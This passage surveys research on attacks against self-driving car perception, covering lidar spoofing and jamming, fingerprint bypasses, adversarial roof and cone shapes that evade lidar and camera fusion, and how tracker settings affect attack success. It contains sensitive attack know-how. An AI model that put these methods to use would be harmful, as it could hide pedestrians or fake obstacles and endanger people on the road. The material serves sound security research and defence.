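Cao and colleagues propose a simpler defence, which looks for any horizontal gap of more than 1 degree with no points. It detected the attack in all 611 attacked scans they recorded and raised no false alarms in 75 normal ones. It also correctly classified 99.98% of the KITTI scans as normal. At ten scans a second, the remaining 0.02% would mean a false alarm about every eight minutes, which is too often for a car to make an emergency stop each time.

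According to *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), PLA-LiDAR, a 2023 attack by Jin and colleagues, injected thousands of points, could both create and hide objects, and was tested with moving vehicles.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

In 2017, Shin and colleagues had already suggested making a lidar's pulses unpredictable. They also proposed using several lidars with overlapping views and narrowing the angle from which each one accepts light. A narrower angle excludes more pulses from other sources, but it reduces the lidar's range and sensitivity.

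Many newer lidars fire their pulses at slightly random times. If the time of each pulse varies unpredictably by up to 100 nanoseconds, the points that an attacker meant to place at one distance scatter over 15 metres and no longer form the shape of a car. Guesmi and Shafique compare nine lidars. Five of the six introduced from 2019 onwards randomise their timing, but none of the three older models do. Some newer lidars also add a fingerprint to their pulses. They appear to send two pulses for each measurement, vary the interval between them and reject echoes with a different interval.

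The early attacks were not tested against these features. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, point out that earlier studies relied on the VLP-16, which has neither feature, and that studies of false objects assumed, without demonstrating it, that an attacker could inject any chosen pattern. This weakens the results of the 2019 and 2020 attacks, whose success rates came mostly from inserting points digitally. Sato and colleagues tested nine commercial lidars and found weaknesses in both older and newer models, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*.

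Randomness protects better against false objects than against missing ones. Sato and colleagues developed a removal attack that works without prediction by flooding the receiver with pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar's own. Nearly every measurement then receives several false returns, and the real echo is lost among them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the outcome as nearly random noise that contains no trace of the original scene.

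A search for gaps would probably miss this attack, because it fills the attacked region with random points instead of emptying it. However, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that sudden changes in point density typically reveal jamming, and that the effect ends when the interference does. A car that recognised the noise could slow down, but it still couldn't locate the pedestrian.

Pulse fingerprinting was the next promising defense, because a lidar that checks the interval between pulses should reject most of the flood. *WIP* (Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues, 2024) presented an adaptive version of the attack that gets past this defense by using partial knowledge of the lidar's scan timing to concentrate pulses where they are most effective. In later tests, this version removed more than 96% of the points within the attacked angle despite fingerprinting.

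Two proposals from 2026 therefore change the sensor's own processing. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* presents a lidar chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot. The design assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works and can fire at any time and strength but cannot guess those parameters. *Neural Reconstruction* trains a network to recover the real scene from the full waveform, the complete record of the light that reaches the receiver. The finished point cloud no longer contains enough information for this.

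### Aiming at a car at driving speed

Even a perfect pulse fails if it misses the lidar, which is only a few centimetres across and on a moving car. At 100 metres, an aiming error of 1 degree misses by 1.7 metres. A car at 35 km/h moves almost half a metre in 50 milliseconds, so a laser mount that reacts that late can also miss.

Until 2024, no attack had succeeded against a car moving faster than 5 km/h. A second work-in-progress paper, *WIP* (2024), then reported tests of a new tracking and aiming method against a car approaching at 35 km/h. A real laser at the roadside made a pedestrian undetectable with a success rate of at least 90%. This is much stronger evidence of danger than the 5 km/h test, because a car at 35 km/h needs about 16 metres to brake gently.

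If the 90% is a share of scans, the detector would still find the pedestrian about once a second. These scattered detections may never start a track, since a tracker normally waits for several in a row. But if the car had detected the pedestrian before the attack began, they might be enough to maintain the existing track. An attacker therefore gains a lot by starting early, at long range.

Researchers tried to reach this range in work published in 2025. They located the lidar with an infrared camera, aimed the laser with a high-precision motor and improved its optics for long distances. They warn that at 100 metres even small optical distortions, detection errors or motor delays can shift the beam by several metres, so an attack at that distance places far higher demands on the equipment than a bench test does.

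*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* also starts from the difficulty of spoofing a moving vehicle's lidar, which requires precise aim, tight timing and uninterrupted contact with the sensor. It proposes hiding malware inside the lidar instead and activating it remotely with a modulated signal. The attacker would no longer have to keep a laser on the car, but would first need to get the malware into the sensor.

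Spoofing can also cause harm without affecting object detection. A car that works out its position by matching successive lidar scans can miscalculate it if false points distort the match. Such attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where many real features keep the match correct. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made them considerably more successful there by changing the shape of the injected points over time. The attack still depends on placing points deliberately, so random pulse timing may limit it. The paper also proposes a defence that needs no new lidar. The car compares the movement it calculates from the scans with the movement measured by its inertial sensors, which a laser can't influence.

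## Objects shaped to escape lidar, and cars that combine lidar with cameras

A spoofing laser has to stay aimed at the lidar while the car moves, whereas a solid object needs no aiming or timing and every scan records it. Lidar measures distance and is largely unaffected by colour, so stickers and paint barely change its readings. An attacker who wants to hide an object from lidar has to change the object's shape or add another object to it.

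### From shape to points

A lidar sends its beams in fixed directions, and each beam records a point on the first surface it meets:

pᵢ = tᵢ · rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the direction of beam i and tᵢ the distance to that surface. A new shape can move a point nearer or farther along its beam, or let the beam pass and hit the road behind. It can't move a point sideways. Attacks that edit the point cloud on a computer have no such limit, which makes them easier than physical ones.

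An object on the road also produces few points. The Velodyne HDL-64E, a 64-beam lidar that many of these studies use, takes a measurement about every 0.4 degrees vertically and 0.18 degrees horizontally. At 10 metres, a cube with 50 cm edges spans 2.9 degrees, so it produces around 7 rows of 16 points, or 112 in total. At 20 metres, it produces about a quarter as many.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) optimised such a shape with a method called LiDAR-Adv, described in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*. They represent the object as a mesh, a surface of small triangles whose corners the optimiser can move. A simulated lidar casts beams onto the mesh, records where they hit, and deletes the background points that the object would block. The detector processes this scan, and the optimiser uses the gradient of the detector's output to move each corner.

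The gradient vanishes at one step. Apollo counts the points in each cell of its grid, and a point that moves by a millimetre usually stays in its cell, so the count does not change. LiDAR-Adv replaces the count with a smooth version that divides each point among the eight nearest cells. In a grid with cells one unit wide, a cell's share is

w = (1 − |Δx|) · (1 − |Δy|) · (1 − |Δz|),

where Δx, Δy and Δz are the distances from the point to the cell's centre. A point that lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 units from the centre of its own cell gives that cell 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.504, although the true count is 1. A shape optimised on such wrong counts may fail against the real detector. The researchers therefore used a steeper curve, which brings the share close to 1 but still has a usable gradient.

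The optimiser minimises Apollo's confidence in the area of the object, plus a penalty for large or uneven changes that keeps the surface smooth enough to print. Cao and colleagues tested the method at 45 combinations of position and orientation. Apollo missed objects with 50 cm edges in 71% of these tests and objects with 75 cm edges in 51%, a lower rate probably because larger objects produce more points. A black-box version, which alters the mesh at random and keeps the best results, reached 62% for the smaller objects and 36% for the larger ones.

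In a road test, one object has to work from many positions, so the researchers averaged the loss over positions and orientations, as in EOT. They printed the result at full size and drove past it with a lidar on the car. Apollo missed the object in all 36 scans. However, Apollo also missed an ordinary box of the same size in 6 of 18 scans, so it often missed small objects even without an attack.

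### A car hidden by its roof load

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, used a shaped object to hide a whole car from lidar detectors. They placed it on the roof, where people also carry furniture and canoes, and optimised a single shape to work on every car in the KITTI driving dataset. The shape starts as a flattened ball and can become up to 1.4 metres wide.

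The optimiser minimises

L = −Σ IoU(box, true box) · ln(1 − s) + λ · L_lap.

The sum covers every candidate box whose score s and IoU with the car are both above 0.1. As with camera detectors, the attack has to suppress all the boxes on the car, and the IoU gives the most weight to those that fit best. L_lap penalises a rough surface, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Some lidar detectors have no usable gradient, so for their comparison of detectors Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. In each round it keeps the best of 16 shapes and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering earlier ones. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each detector missed with the object on the roof:

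| Shape optimised on | PIXOR (%) | PointRCNN (%) | PointPillars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3 | 20.1 | 8.2 |
| PointRCNN | 33.3 | 32.3 | 20.5 |
| PointPillars | 54.9 | 28.4 | 57.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 80% is for a variant of PIXOR that also measures point density. The attack was least effective against PointRCNN. Tu and colleagues suspect this is because PointRCNN proposes a box for every point, and a nearby car has too many points for the attack to suppress all the proposals. The success rate against PointRCNN was close to zero near the lidar and rose with distance, so the object mostly hid distant cars.

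In these rates, a car counts as missed if no predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with it, seen from above. As with the patches that hide pedestrians, such a threshold exaggerates the danger. If the detector places the box of a 4-by-2-metre car 75 cm too far back, the IoU is 0.68 and the attack counts as a success.

Ordinary roof loads also hid cars from PIXOR. An unaltered couch hid 23.3% of cars and a canoe 26.9%. Moving the surface of these objects by up to 3 cm raised the figures to 68.6% for the couch and 59.5% for the canoe. PIXOR's training data contained few cars with loaded roofs. After Tu and colleagues retrained it with random shapes on car roofs, a newly optimised object hid only 14.4% of cars, compared with 77.3% before, and accuracy on normal scans did not fall. All these tests were simulated by adding computed points to real scans.

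### Repeating the attacks on other detectors

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, found the research on such objects hard to reproduce, because few groups share their code or set-ups and their hardware differs. They re-ran the roof attack on five detectors with its original settings, and compared it with an unoptimised ball and with their own version of the attack. The table gives the share of average precision for 3D boxes that each detector lost:

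| Object on the roof | PointPillars (%) | PointRCNN (%) | PV-RCNN (%) | Voxel R-CNN (%) | SECOND (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised ball | 26.3 | 15.3 | 21.5 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Method of Tu and colleagues | 36.3 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 21.5 | 12.7 |
| Method of Cheng and colleagues | 44.0 | 35.2 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 17.5 |

Putting any large object on the roof causes much of the damage. On PV-RCNN, the optimised shape from 2020 did less harm than the ball it started from. Cheng and colleagues then tested their objects, optimised on KITTI, in scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, where the ball did more damage than any optimised shape on two of the five detectors.

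The 2020 method reduced PointPillars' average precision by only 12.2% when measured from above, as Tu and colleagues had done. Tu and colleagues had reported that 57.5% of cars went undetected. The figures don't directly contradict each other, because lost precision and missed cars are different measures, but it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the different measures and how much from the set-up.

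The optimised shapes had a clearer advantage in CARLA when one simulated car followed another. PointPillars had a mean average precision of 0.67 with nothing on the roof, 0.56 with the ball, 0.51 with the 2020 method and 0.37 with one of the new shapes. Cheng and colleagues also printed an object and showed that it worked with a real lidar, on a small model car. They left physical tests out of their standard procedure because such tests are expensive and hard for other groups to repeat.

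All of these detectors date from 2021 or earlier. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, asked whether newer ones are more robust. They compared two older detectors with two newer ones, using attacks that edit the points or the network's internal features on a computer. On cars in the nuScenes dataset, the detectors lost these shares of their average precision:

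| Detector | Points shifted (%) | Points added (%) | Points removed (%) | Black-box attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older, columns) | 10.0 | 85.4 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| PillarNeSt (newer, columns) | 20.2 | 32.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint (older, cubes) | 65.5 | 3.9 | 15.1 | −0.1 |
| FocalFormer3D (newer, cubes) | 38.9 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 0.3 |

The weakness depends more on how a detector groups its points than on its age. Detectors that group points into vertical columns tolerate small shifts but react strongly to added points, and the reverse is true for detectors that use small cubes. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are as vulnerable as older ones, although in the table the newer models' worst losses for cars are much smaller. The newer models show no such advantage for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. FocalFormer3D lost 81.5% of its precision when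 points shifted, and PillarNeSt lost more than PointPillars when the attack added points.

They also conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, but they tested only one, *LiDAttack* (2024). Its developers report that a printed object beside a bicycle misled a detector outdoors. The genetic algorithm of Tu and colleagues, which also needed only a detector's outputs, hid most cars from PIXOR.

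### How a second sensor could help

Many self-driving cars combine lidar with cameras, which engineers call sensor fusion. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish three designs:

- In cascaded fusion, one sensor's detections guide the other's detector. For example, the camera finds a car in the image, and a second network looks for the car's 3D position only among the lidar points in that direction.
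- In feature-level fusion, a single network merges what it has extracted from the image and from the point cloud before it draws any boxes.
- In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines the two lists of objects. Apollo and Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system, do this with fixed rules.

Proponents of combining lidar with cameras as a defence argue that an attacker rarely fools both sensors at once, so the car can rely on the one that wasn't fooled. For example, a sticker meant to fool the camera doesn't change the lidar points, and spoofed lidar points don't appear in the camera image.

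How much combining lidar with cameras helps depends on how the software merges their detections. If it reports an object when either sensor detects one, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an object but only one to fabricate an object. If it requires both sensors to agree, fabrication becomes harder and hiding becomes easier. No simple rule makes both attacks harder, and when the sensors disagree, the software has to decide which one is wrong.

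### One shape that escapes both sensors

A change of shape affects the camera image as well as the lidar points. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used this in an attack called MSF-ADV, which hides one printed object from both sensors. It renders the same mesh into a camera image and a lidar scan, so that the two views match, and minimises

E[ C_lidar(t(S)) + C_camera(t(S)) ] + λ · L_r(S).

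S is the object's shape, t is a random rotation and position, and E is the average over all such rotations and positions. C_lidar and C_camera are the two detectors' confidence that an object is there, and L_r keeps the surface smooth. The fixed rules that combine the detections have no usable gradient, but the attack doesn't need one because the rules can't recover an object that neither detector reports.

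Cao and colleagues reshaped a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, moving each corner of the mesh by about 3.4 cm on average. They tested each object in 100 KITTI scenes against four combinations of lidar and camera detectors from Apollo and Autoware.AI, and counted a success only if both detectors missed the object. Both missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in 91% to 97%. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes.

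In most tests the object stood 7 metres ahead of the car. The researchers give this as the braking distance at 40 km/h, but a car that brakes gently needs 21 metres. The attack also works at that distance, since the cone escaped detection in more than 95% of cases between 5 and 35 metres.

Apollo then drove towards the cone at 30 km/h in a simulator. It hit the shaped cone in all 100 runs, and stopped in front of a normal cone in another 100. Neither sensor detected the shaped cone in any frame, so the tracker had no detections to track. Hitting an ordinary cone does little damage, so Cao and colleagues assume a much heavier one.

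There is less evidence from real sensors. The team had a car with a lidar only early in the project, and used it to test a 75 cm cube against the lidar detector alone. The detector found the shaped cube in 1 of 108 scans and an ordinary box in 84 of 99. To test both sensors, the team built a miniature road at about one seventh of full size, with a phone as the camera. Both detectors missed the shaped cone at 18 of 20 positions and the normal cone at only one. At full scale, these positions would be just 3 to 3.5 metres from the car.

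The attack also assumes white-box access to both detectors. In a transfer test with the toy car, shapes optimised for one combination of detectors fooled the other combinations about 75% of the time, but the test used only two lidar and two camera models.

### False points in line with a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues found a way to fabricate an object for both lidar and camera by spoofing only the lidar, though this would seem to require a false image too. They first repeated the earlier attack, which places the points of a false car on an empty stretch of road. It had succeeded over 80% of the time against a detector that uses only lidar, but its success rate was mostly below 5% against three of four fusion detectors. Those three were Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet, which use cascaded fusion, and AVOD, which merges features. The fourth, EPNET, remained vulnerable, but nearly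 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

A single camera can't measure distance, however. By the pinhole relation, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres as about 72 pixels wide, the same as an object 2.3 metres wide at 32 metres. The camera's box around a real car therefore corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that widens with distance. False lidar points anywhere inside the frustum match the camera's detection.

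The frustum attack places false lidar points in the same viewing cone as a real car, either in front of the car or behind it. The attacker needs to know the car's rough position but not how the detector works, and a random cluster of points worked about as well as the outline of a vehicle. In one example, a car 25 metres away produced 238 real points, but 20 false points placed 7 metres behind it made Frustum PointNet report the car at the false position and nothing at the real one. This detector allows one object per viewing cone, so the false object replaced the real one.

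Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million attacks on seven detectors, varying the number of points from 2 to 200 and their distance from the car. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one setting produced a false object. At 35 metres, some setting also hid half of the cars from every detector except EPNET. These figures count every car for which some setting worked, so an attacker who has to choose the setting in advance would have a lower success rate on a single attempt.

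CARLO, which checks for laser beams passing through a detected car, hardly helps. Beams directed towards a false car behind a real one stop at the real one, so few pass through the false car. CARLO missed at least 99.7% of the successful attacks on the fusion detectors in a sample with points 5 to 16 metres behind the real car.

The physical test used an older lidar, the VLP-16, with the laser just behind the target car. The false points moved smoothly nearer and farther, but the car with the lidar stood still throughout. The random pulse timing of newer lidars would probably weaken this attack too.

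To test Apollo, the researchers recorded a drive in a simulator, added false points between the self-driving car and the vehicle ahead, and ran Apollo on the altered recording. When they replayed its commands in the simulator, the car braked hard and stopped in its lane. Because Apollo processed a recording, the test did not cover how sensor data would change once the car reacted.

### What fusion costs an attacker

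The two studies tested different designs, and neither tested all three against both attacks:

| Fusion design | Systems | False points on empty road | False points in a viewing cone | Object shaped for both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded | Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet | mostly below 5% | some setting works for nearly every car at 15–40 m | not tested |
| Feature-level | AVOD, EPNET | AVOD mostly below 5%, EPNET vulnerable | some setting works for nearly every car at 15–40 m | not tested |
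| Late, with fixed rules | Apollo; Autoware.AI for the shaped object only | not reported | hard braking in a replayed simulation | 91–100% of scenes |

Fusion protects best against attacks that ignore the camera. It cuts the success rate of simple lidar spoofing from over 80% to a few percent. An attacker who uses the viewing cone can avoid most of this drop without a better laser or any knowledge of the software. But with the aiming demonstrated so far, the laser has to be roughly in line with a real vehicle, for example on that vehicle or on a taller one behind it. Vehicles in the same lane are often lined up this way.

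To hide a shaped object from both lidar and camera, an attacker needs white-box access to a second detector. Adding the camera does not seem to have made a working shape much harder to find. LiDAR-Adv hid its 50 cm objects from lidar alone at 71% of positions, and MSF-ADV hid a cone from both sensors in every scene, although the two attacks used different objects and were tested on different versions of Apollo.

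Fusion can even let an attacker choose which sensor to target. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacks fusion detectors through the camera alone, using a patch on the target vehicle, even though these detectors rely more on lidar. Feature-level fusion is vulnerable because changes in the image can directly affect the merged result, whereas late fusion still has a separate list of lidar detections.

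Later attacks use shaped objects in cases that MSF-ADV did not cover. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) optimises both the shape and the surface pattern of an object against a detector with feature-level fusion. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) needs only the detectors' confidence scores, not white-box access. *AdvMTO* (2026) aims to hide an object from camera, lidar and detectors that also use earlier frames. A shape optimised on single frames may not fool detectors that use earlier frames.

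## Why a tracker absorbs most detection errors

A planner works with tracks, which continue through short gaps in the detections. A simple motion model and two settings determine how long a track can continue without detections, and therefore how reliable an attack on the detector has to be.

### Predicting and correcting a position

Driving software usually tracks by detection, in which a separate detector supplies the boxes and the tracker links them over time. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) introduced SORT, a minimal tracker of this kind that processes 260 frames a second on one processor core. In each frame, SORT follows the usual steps of prediction, matching and correction, then creates and deletes tracks.

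The prediction comes from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a motion model with noisy measurements. The tracker stores a position p and a velocity v for each object and assumes that the velocity stays constant until the next frame. For the horizontal position of a box's centre, this gives

p_pred = p + v · Δt,

where Δt is the time between frames. If the detector then reports the box at position z, the filter corrects both values:

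p_new = p_pred + K₁ · (z − p_pred)

v_new = v + K₂ · (z − p_pred).

The gains K₁ and K₂ set how strongly the filter reacts to the detection. The first is

K₁ = P / (P + cov),

where P is the variance of the predicted position and cov is the engineers' estimate of the detector's noise. A large cov makes the track follow its own prediction, and a small one makes it follow the detector. According to Jia and colleagues, engineers usually set cov between 0.01 and 10.

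Suppose a car's box is centred at 600 pixels and moves right by 4 pixels per frame. The tracker predicts 604, but the detector reports 610. With K₁ at 0.5 and K₂ at 0.1 per frame, the new position is 607 and the new velocity is 4.6, so only half of the 6-pixel difference reaches the track's position. If the detector instead misses the car for three frames, the tracker skips the correction and moves the box to 604, then 608, then 612, so the planner still receives a car. P grows with each uncorrected prediction, which gives the next detection more weight.

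### Matching boxes to tracks

Before it can correct a track, the tracker has to work out which detection belongs to it. The usual measure is the IoU between each predicted box and each detected one. Two cars driving close together might produce these values:

| | Detection A | Detection B |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Track 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total IoU. Here it matches track 1 to B and track 2 to A, for a total of 1.00. A tracker that took the best pair first would match track 1 to A and leave track 2 with B, which it barely overlaps, for a total of 0.64. SORT also rejects any match below a minimum IoU. An unmatched track counts as missed in that frame, and an unmatched detection may be a new object.

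### When a track starts and ends

A tracker uses two thresholds to decide when to create and delete tracks. It creates a track only after the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames (the hit count), which filters out occasional false detections. It deletes the track after the detector has missed the object in R consecutive frames (the reserved age).

With H = 4 and R = 6, a car that the detector finds from frame 1 gets a track in frame 4. If the detector misses it in frames 10 to 14, the track continues, and the detection in frame 15 resets the count of misses. If the detector then misses it in frames 20 to 25, the tracker deletes the track in frame 25. The detector finds the car again in frame 26, but the car has no track until frame 29.

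### The 98% argument

Jia and colleagues first applied these rules to attacks in a preprint in May 2019. They set R to twice the camera's frame rate and H to a fifth of the frame rate, so at 30 frames a second R = 60 and H = 6. A hiding attack must then succeed in 60 consecutive frames (two seconds) to delete a track, because a single detection resets the count. Since 59 successes out of 60 are not enough, they put the required success rate above 98.3% and said that no earlier attack had come close. The best road result they cited was the 72% that Zhao and colleagues measured at 30 km/h.

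The settings require an attack to succeed on 60 frames in a row, but a success rate is a poor way to express this requirement. If each frame has an independent 59/60 chance of success, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (59/60)⁶⁰, or 36%. The success rate per frame must be 98.9% for a 50% chance of 60 in a row, and 99.9% for a 95% chance.

On the other hand, an attacker may have more than 60 frames to work with. With a success rate p and independent frames, the expected number of frames until the first run of R successes is

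(1 − pᴿ) / ((1 − p) · pᴿ).

If an attack succeeds on each frame independently with probability 59/60, it takes an average of 104 frames, or about 3.5 seconds, to reach the 60 consecutive successes that delete a track. A much lower success rate can also be enough if the successes are consecutive. An attack that works for 60 frames and then fails for 60 has a success rate of 50%, and it still deletes the track.

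The claim that no earlier attack had come close is also doubtful. In the parking-lot test by Chen and colleagues in 2018, Faster R-CNN recognised one of the printed signs as a stop sign in only 1 of 405 frames, so it failed to recognise the sign for at least 202 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues set this work aside because its patterns were not robust to different viewing angles. The car in that test was also slow, and the patterns covered most of the sign.

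### Where the 60 frames come from

The rule behind R = 60 comes from Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks*. They chose it because it gave the best accuracy on the training videos of MOT16, a general tracking benchmark rather than a driving system. Their tracker searches each new image for the object itself and can recognise a lost object by its appearance, so keeping the object's record for two seconds makes sense. A tracker that matches boxes only by overlap benefits less from such a long wait.

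Other trackers delete unmatched tracks much sooner. Bewley and colleagues deleted a track after a single missed frame, partly because a constant-velocity model predicts real motion poorly. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), which tracks objects in lidar scans, got its best results by keeping unmatched tracks for two frames. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) reports that 3D trackers typically delete a track after fewer than five missed frames, and proposes never deleting tracks.

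Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list settings for two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware.AI. The table shows how many frames an attack would need on average to delete a track under each setting, if frames were independent:

| Setting | H | R | 70% success rate | 90% success rate | 98.3% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
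| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 25 | 9 | 6 |
| Rule of Zhu and colleagues, 20 frames a second | 4 | 40 | 5.2 million | 667 | 58 |
| Same rule, 30 frames a second | 6 | 60 | 6.6 billion | 5,555 | 104 |

At a success rate of 70%, deleting a track takes less than a second with Apollo's setting but almost seven years with R = 60. The 98% figure therefore applies to only one setting, and the same reasoning gives 83% (5/6) for Apollo and 80% (4/5) for Autoware.AI. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that real systems use smaller values, and they also ran their experiments with R = 5 and H = 2.

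### Why a long reserved age does not always help

Even with R = 60, a track may be useless long before the tracker deletes it. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a stop sign 30 metres ahead, 3 metres to the side and level with the camera. The detector then loses the sign. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sign moves outwards in the image by 1.5 pixels per frame at first and then ever faster, while the tracker keeps the old velocity and box size:

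| Frames missed | Distance to the sign (m) | True position (pixels from centre) | Predicted position (pixels from centre) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | 110 | 109 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 23 | 130 | 123 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 16 | 186 | 146 | 0 |

After one second, the predicted box no longer overlaps the sign. If the detector finds the sign again then, the detection cannot match the old track, and the tracker has to build a new one.

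Jia and colleagues saw something similar when they ran an ordinary hiding attack on 20 driving videos. They counted a success if the object no longer matched any track once the attack stopped. With R = 60, attacks shorter than 60 frames succeeded in up to about 25% of cases. The researchers explain that the car sometimes changed direction while the object was hidden, so the object reappeared away from its predicted position.

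Tracking in 3D reduces this problem, because a sign's position on the road stays fixed even as the sign moves across the image. When *3D Multi-Object Tracking* replaced a filter working in the image with one working in 3D, identity swaps between objects fell from 7 to 0 and interrupted tracks fell from 43 to 15.

### Misses come in runs

The calculations so far treat frames as independent, but consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Jha, Cui and colleagues found that even without an attack, YOLOv3 often missed a vehicle or pedestrian, or placed its box badly, for several frames in a row during ten minutes of simulated driving (*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, 2020).

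An attacker benefits greatly when successful frames come in long stretches. Suppose an attack succeeds in 70% of frames, in stretches that last 30 frames on average, separated by failures that last 13. About 14% of the stretches then reach 60 frames, and the expected wait for 60 successes in a row is about 280 frames, or nine seconds. If each frame succeeded independently, the expected wait would be 6.6 billion frames.

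The main reason for such runs is distance. Wang and colleagues filmed a roadside stop sign from 45 metres down to 4 metres, with and without a printed patch, and measured how often YOLOv5 found it:

| Distance (m) | Ordinary sign detected (%) | Sign with patch detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40–45 | 0 | 0 |
| 35–40 | 25.3 | 0 |
| 30–35 | 52.3 | 3.9 |
| 25–30 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| 20–25 | 98.7 | 88.2 |
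| 15–20 | 100 | 99.7 |
| 5–15 | 100 | 100 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 91.2 |

The patch's average success rate over these distances is 41%, including the stretch beyond 40 metres, where YOLOv5 did not find the ordinary sign either. A car at 50 km/h gets more than 20 misses in a row between 45 and 35 metres, then almost none between 20 and 5 metres, so the average does not describe either stretch. If frames were independent, a 41% rate would produce a run of six misses only once in about 355 frames.

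Runs of misses also occurred in earlier work. In the best stretches that Zhao and colleagues found, YOLOv3 missed the sign in at least 93 of 100 frames. Seven detections can divide 93 misses into at most eight runs, so at least one run lasted 12 frames or more. That is long enough for a tracker with Apollo's setting to delete the track, but not necessarily for one with R = 60.

In 2025, Cao and colleagues filmed a person from a car that approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person reliably when they held a blank sheet of paper, but failed completely when they wore an A4 print of the patch on their chest. The approach takes about ten seconds, or 300 frames at the phone's 30 frames a second, which is long enough for even a track with R = 60 to be dropped. At 50 km/h, the same 20 metres take only 43 frames. If the car had started tracking the person from farther away,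 a track with R = 60 would still exist at impact, although its predicted position might be wrong by then.

### Objects that never get a track

The 98% argument applies only to an object that already has a track. A patch on a stop sign is usually there before the car arrives, so the attacker may only need to stop a track from starting. R does not matter in that case, because the detector must find the sign in H consecutive frames to start a track, and a single miss restarts the count.

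With independent frames and R = 60, the 72% attack by Zhao and colleagues would need 1.3 billion frames on average to delete a track, but it can often prevent one from starting. The detector finds the sign in only 28% of frames, so with H = 4 a new track takes 225 frames on average to start. The 25-metre approach at 30 km/h lasts 90 frames, which gives a track about a one in three chance of starting. With H = 6, the average wait rises to 2,881 frames, so a high hit count that protects the car against false objects also makes real ones easier to hide.

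Distance limits this advantage too. In the measurements by Wang and colleagues with H = 4, the tracker would typically create a track for the ordinary sign at 25 to 30 metres and for the sign with the patch at 20 to 25 metres, a delay of only about 5 metres. In their simulated drives with this and other existing attacks, the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

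### What the hit count means for false objects

A fabrication attack has to produce a false box in H consecutive frames, and the boxes have to overlap enough for the tracker to link them. It needs far fewer frames than a hiding attack does when R is 60, but the attacker may have little time. The AdvRoad posters fooled detectors in 37% to 63% of attempts, and a car at 50 km/h crosses the tested stretch in about six frames. If frames were independent, the chance of at least four false detections in a row within those six frames would be 4% to 27%, and the chance of six would be at most 6%. The real chances are probably higher, since a poster that works in one frame is likely to work in the next.

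Once a false object has a track, the reserved age helps the attacker, because the tracker keeps the object for R frames after the last false detection. That is 0.2 seconds with R = 6 and two seconds with R = 60. *SlowPerception* (2024) uses this to slow down a car's software. The attack keeps each false box in place just long enough for the tracker to accept it, then adds more, so the tracker has more and more tracks to process.

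No setting protects against everything, because a long reserved age preserves false objects as well as real ones, and a high hit count keeps out false objects but delays real ones. Jia and colleagues avoided both thresholds with tracker hijacking, which moves an existing track instead of creating or deleting one.

### Tests of the argument

Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, also concluded that tracking makes attacks harder, but that adversarial examples that consistently fool the detector still work. This is weak confirmation, because their reasoning relies on the result of Jia and colleagues.

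Jha and colleagues described tracking and sensor fusion as an inherent defence against most existing attacks on detectors. In 131 simulated drives with Apollo, they altered the apparent path of a randomly chosen vehicle or pedestrian for 15 to 85 frames, starting at a random moment. Apollo braked hard in three drives and never crashed. The test does not isolate the tracker's effect, because Apollo also had a lidar and many of the chosen objects were probably not in the car's way.

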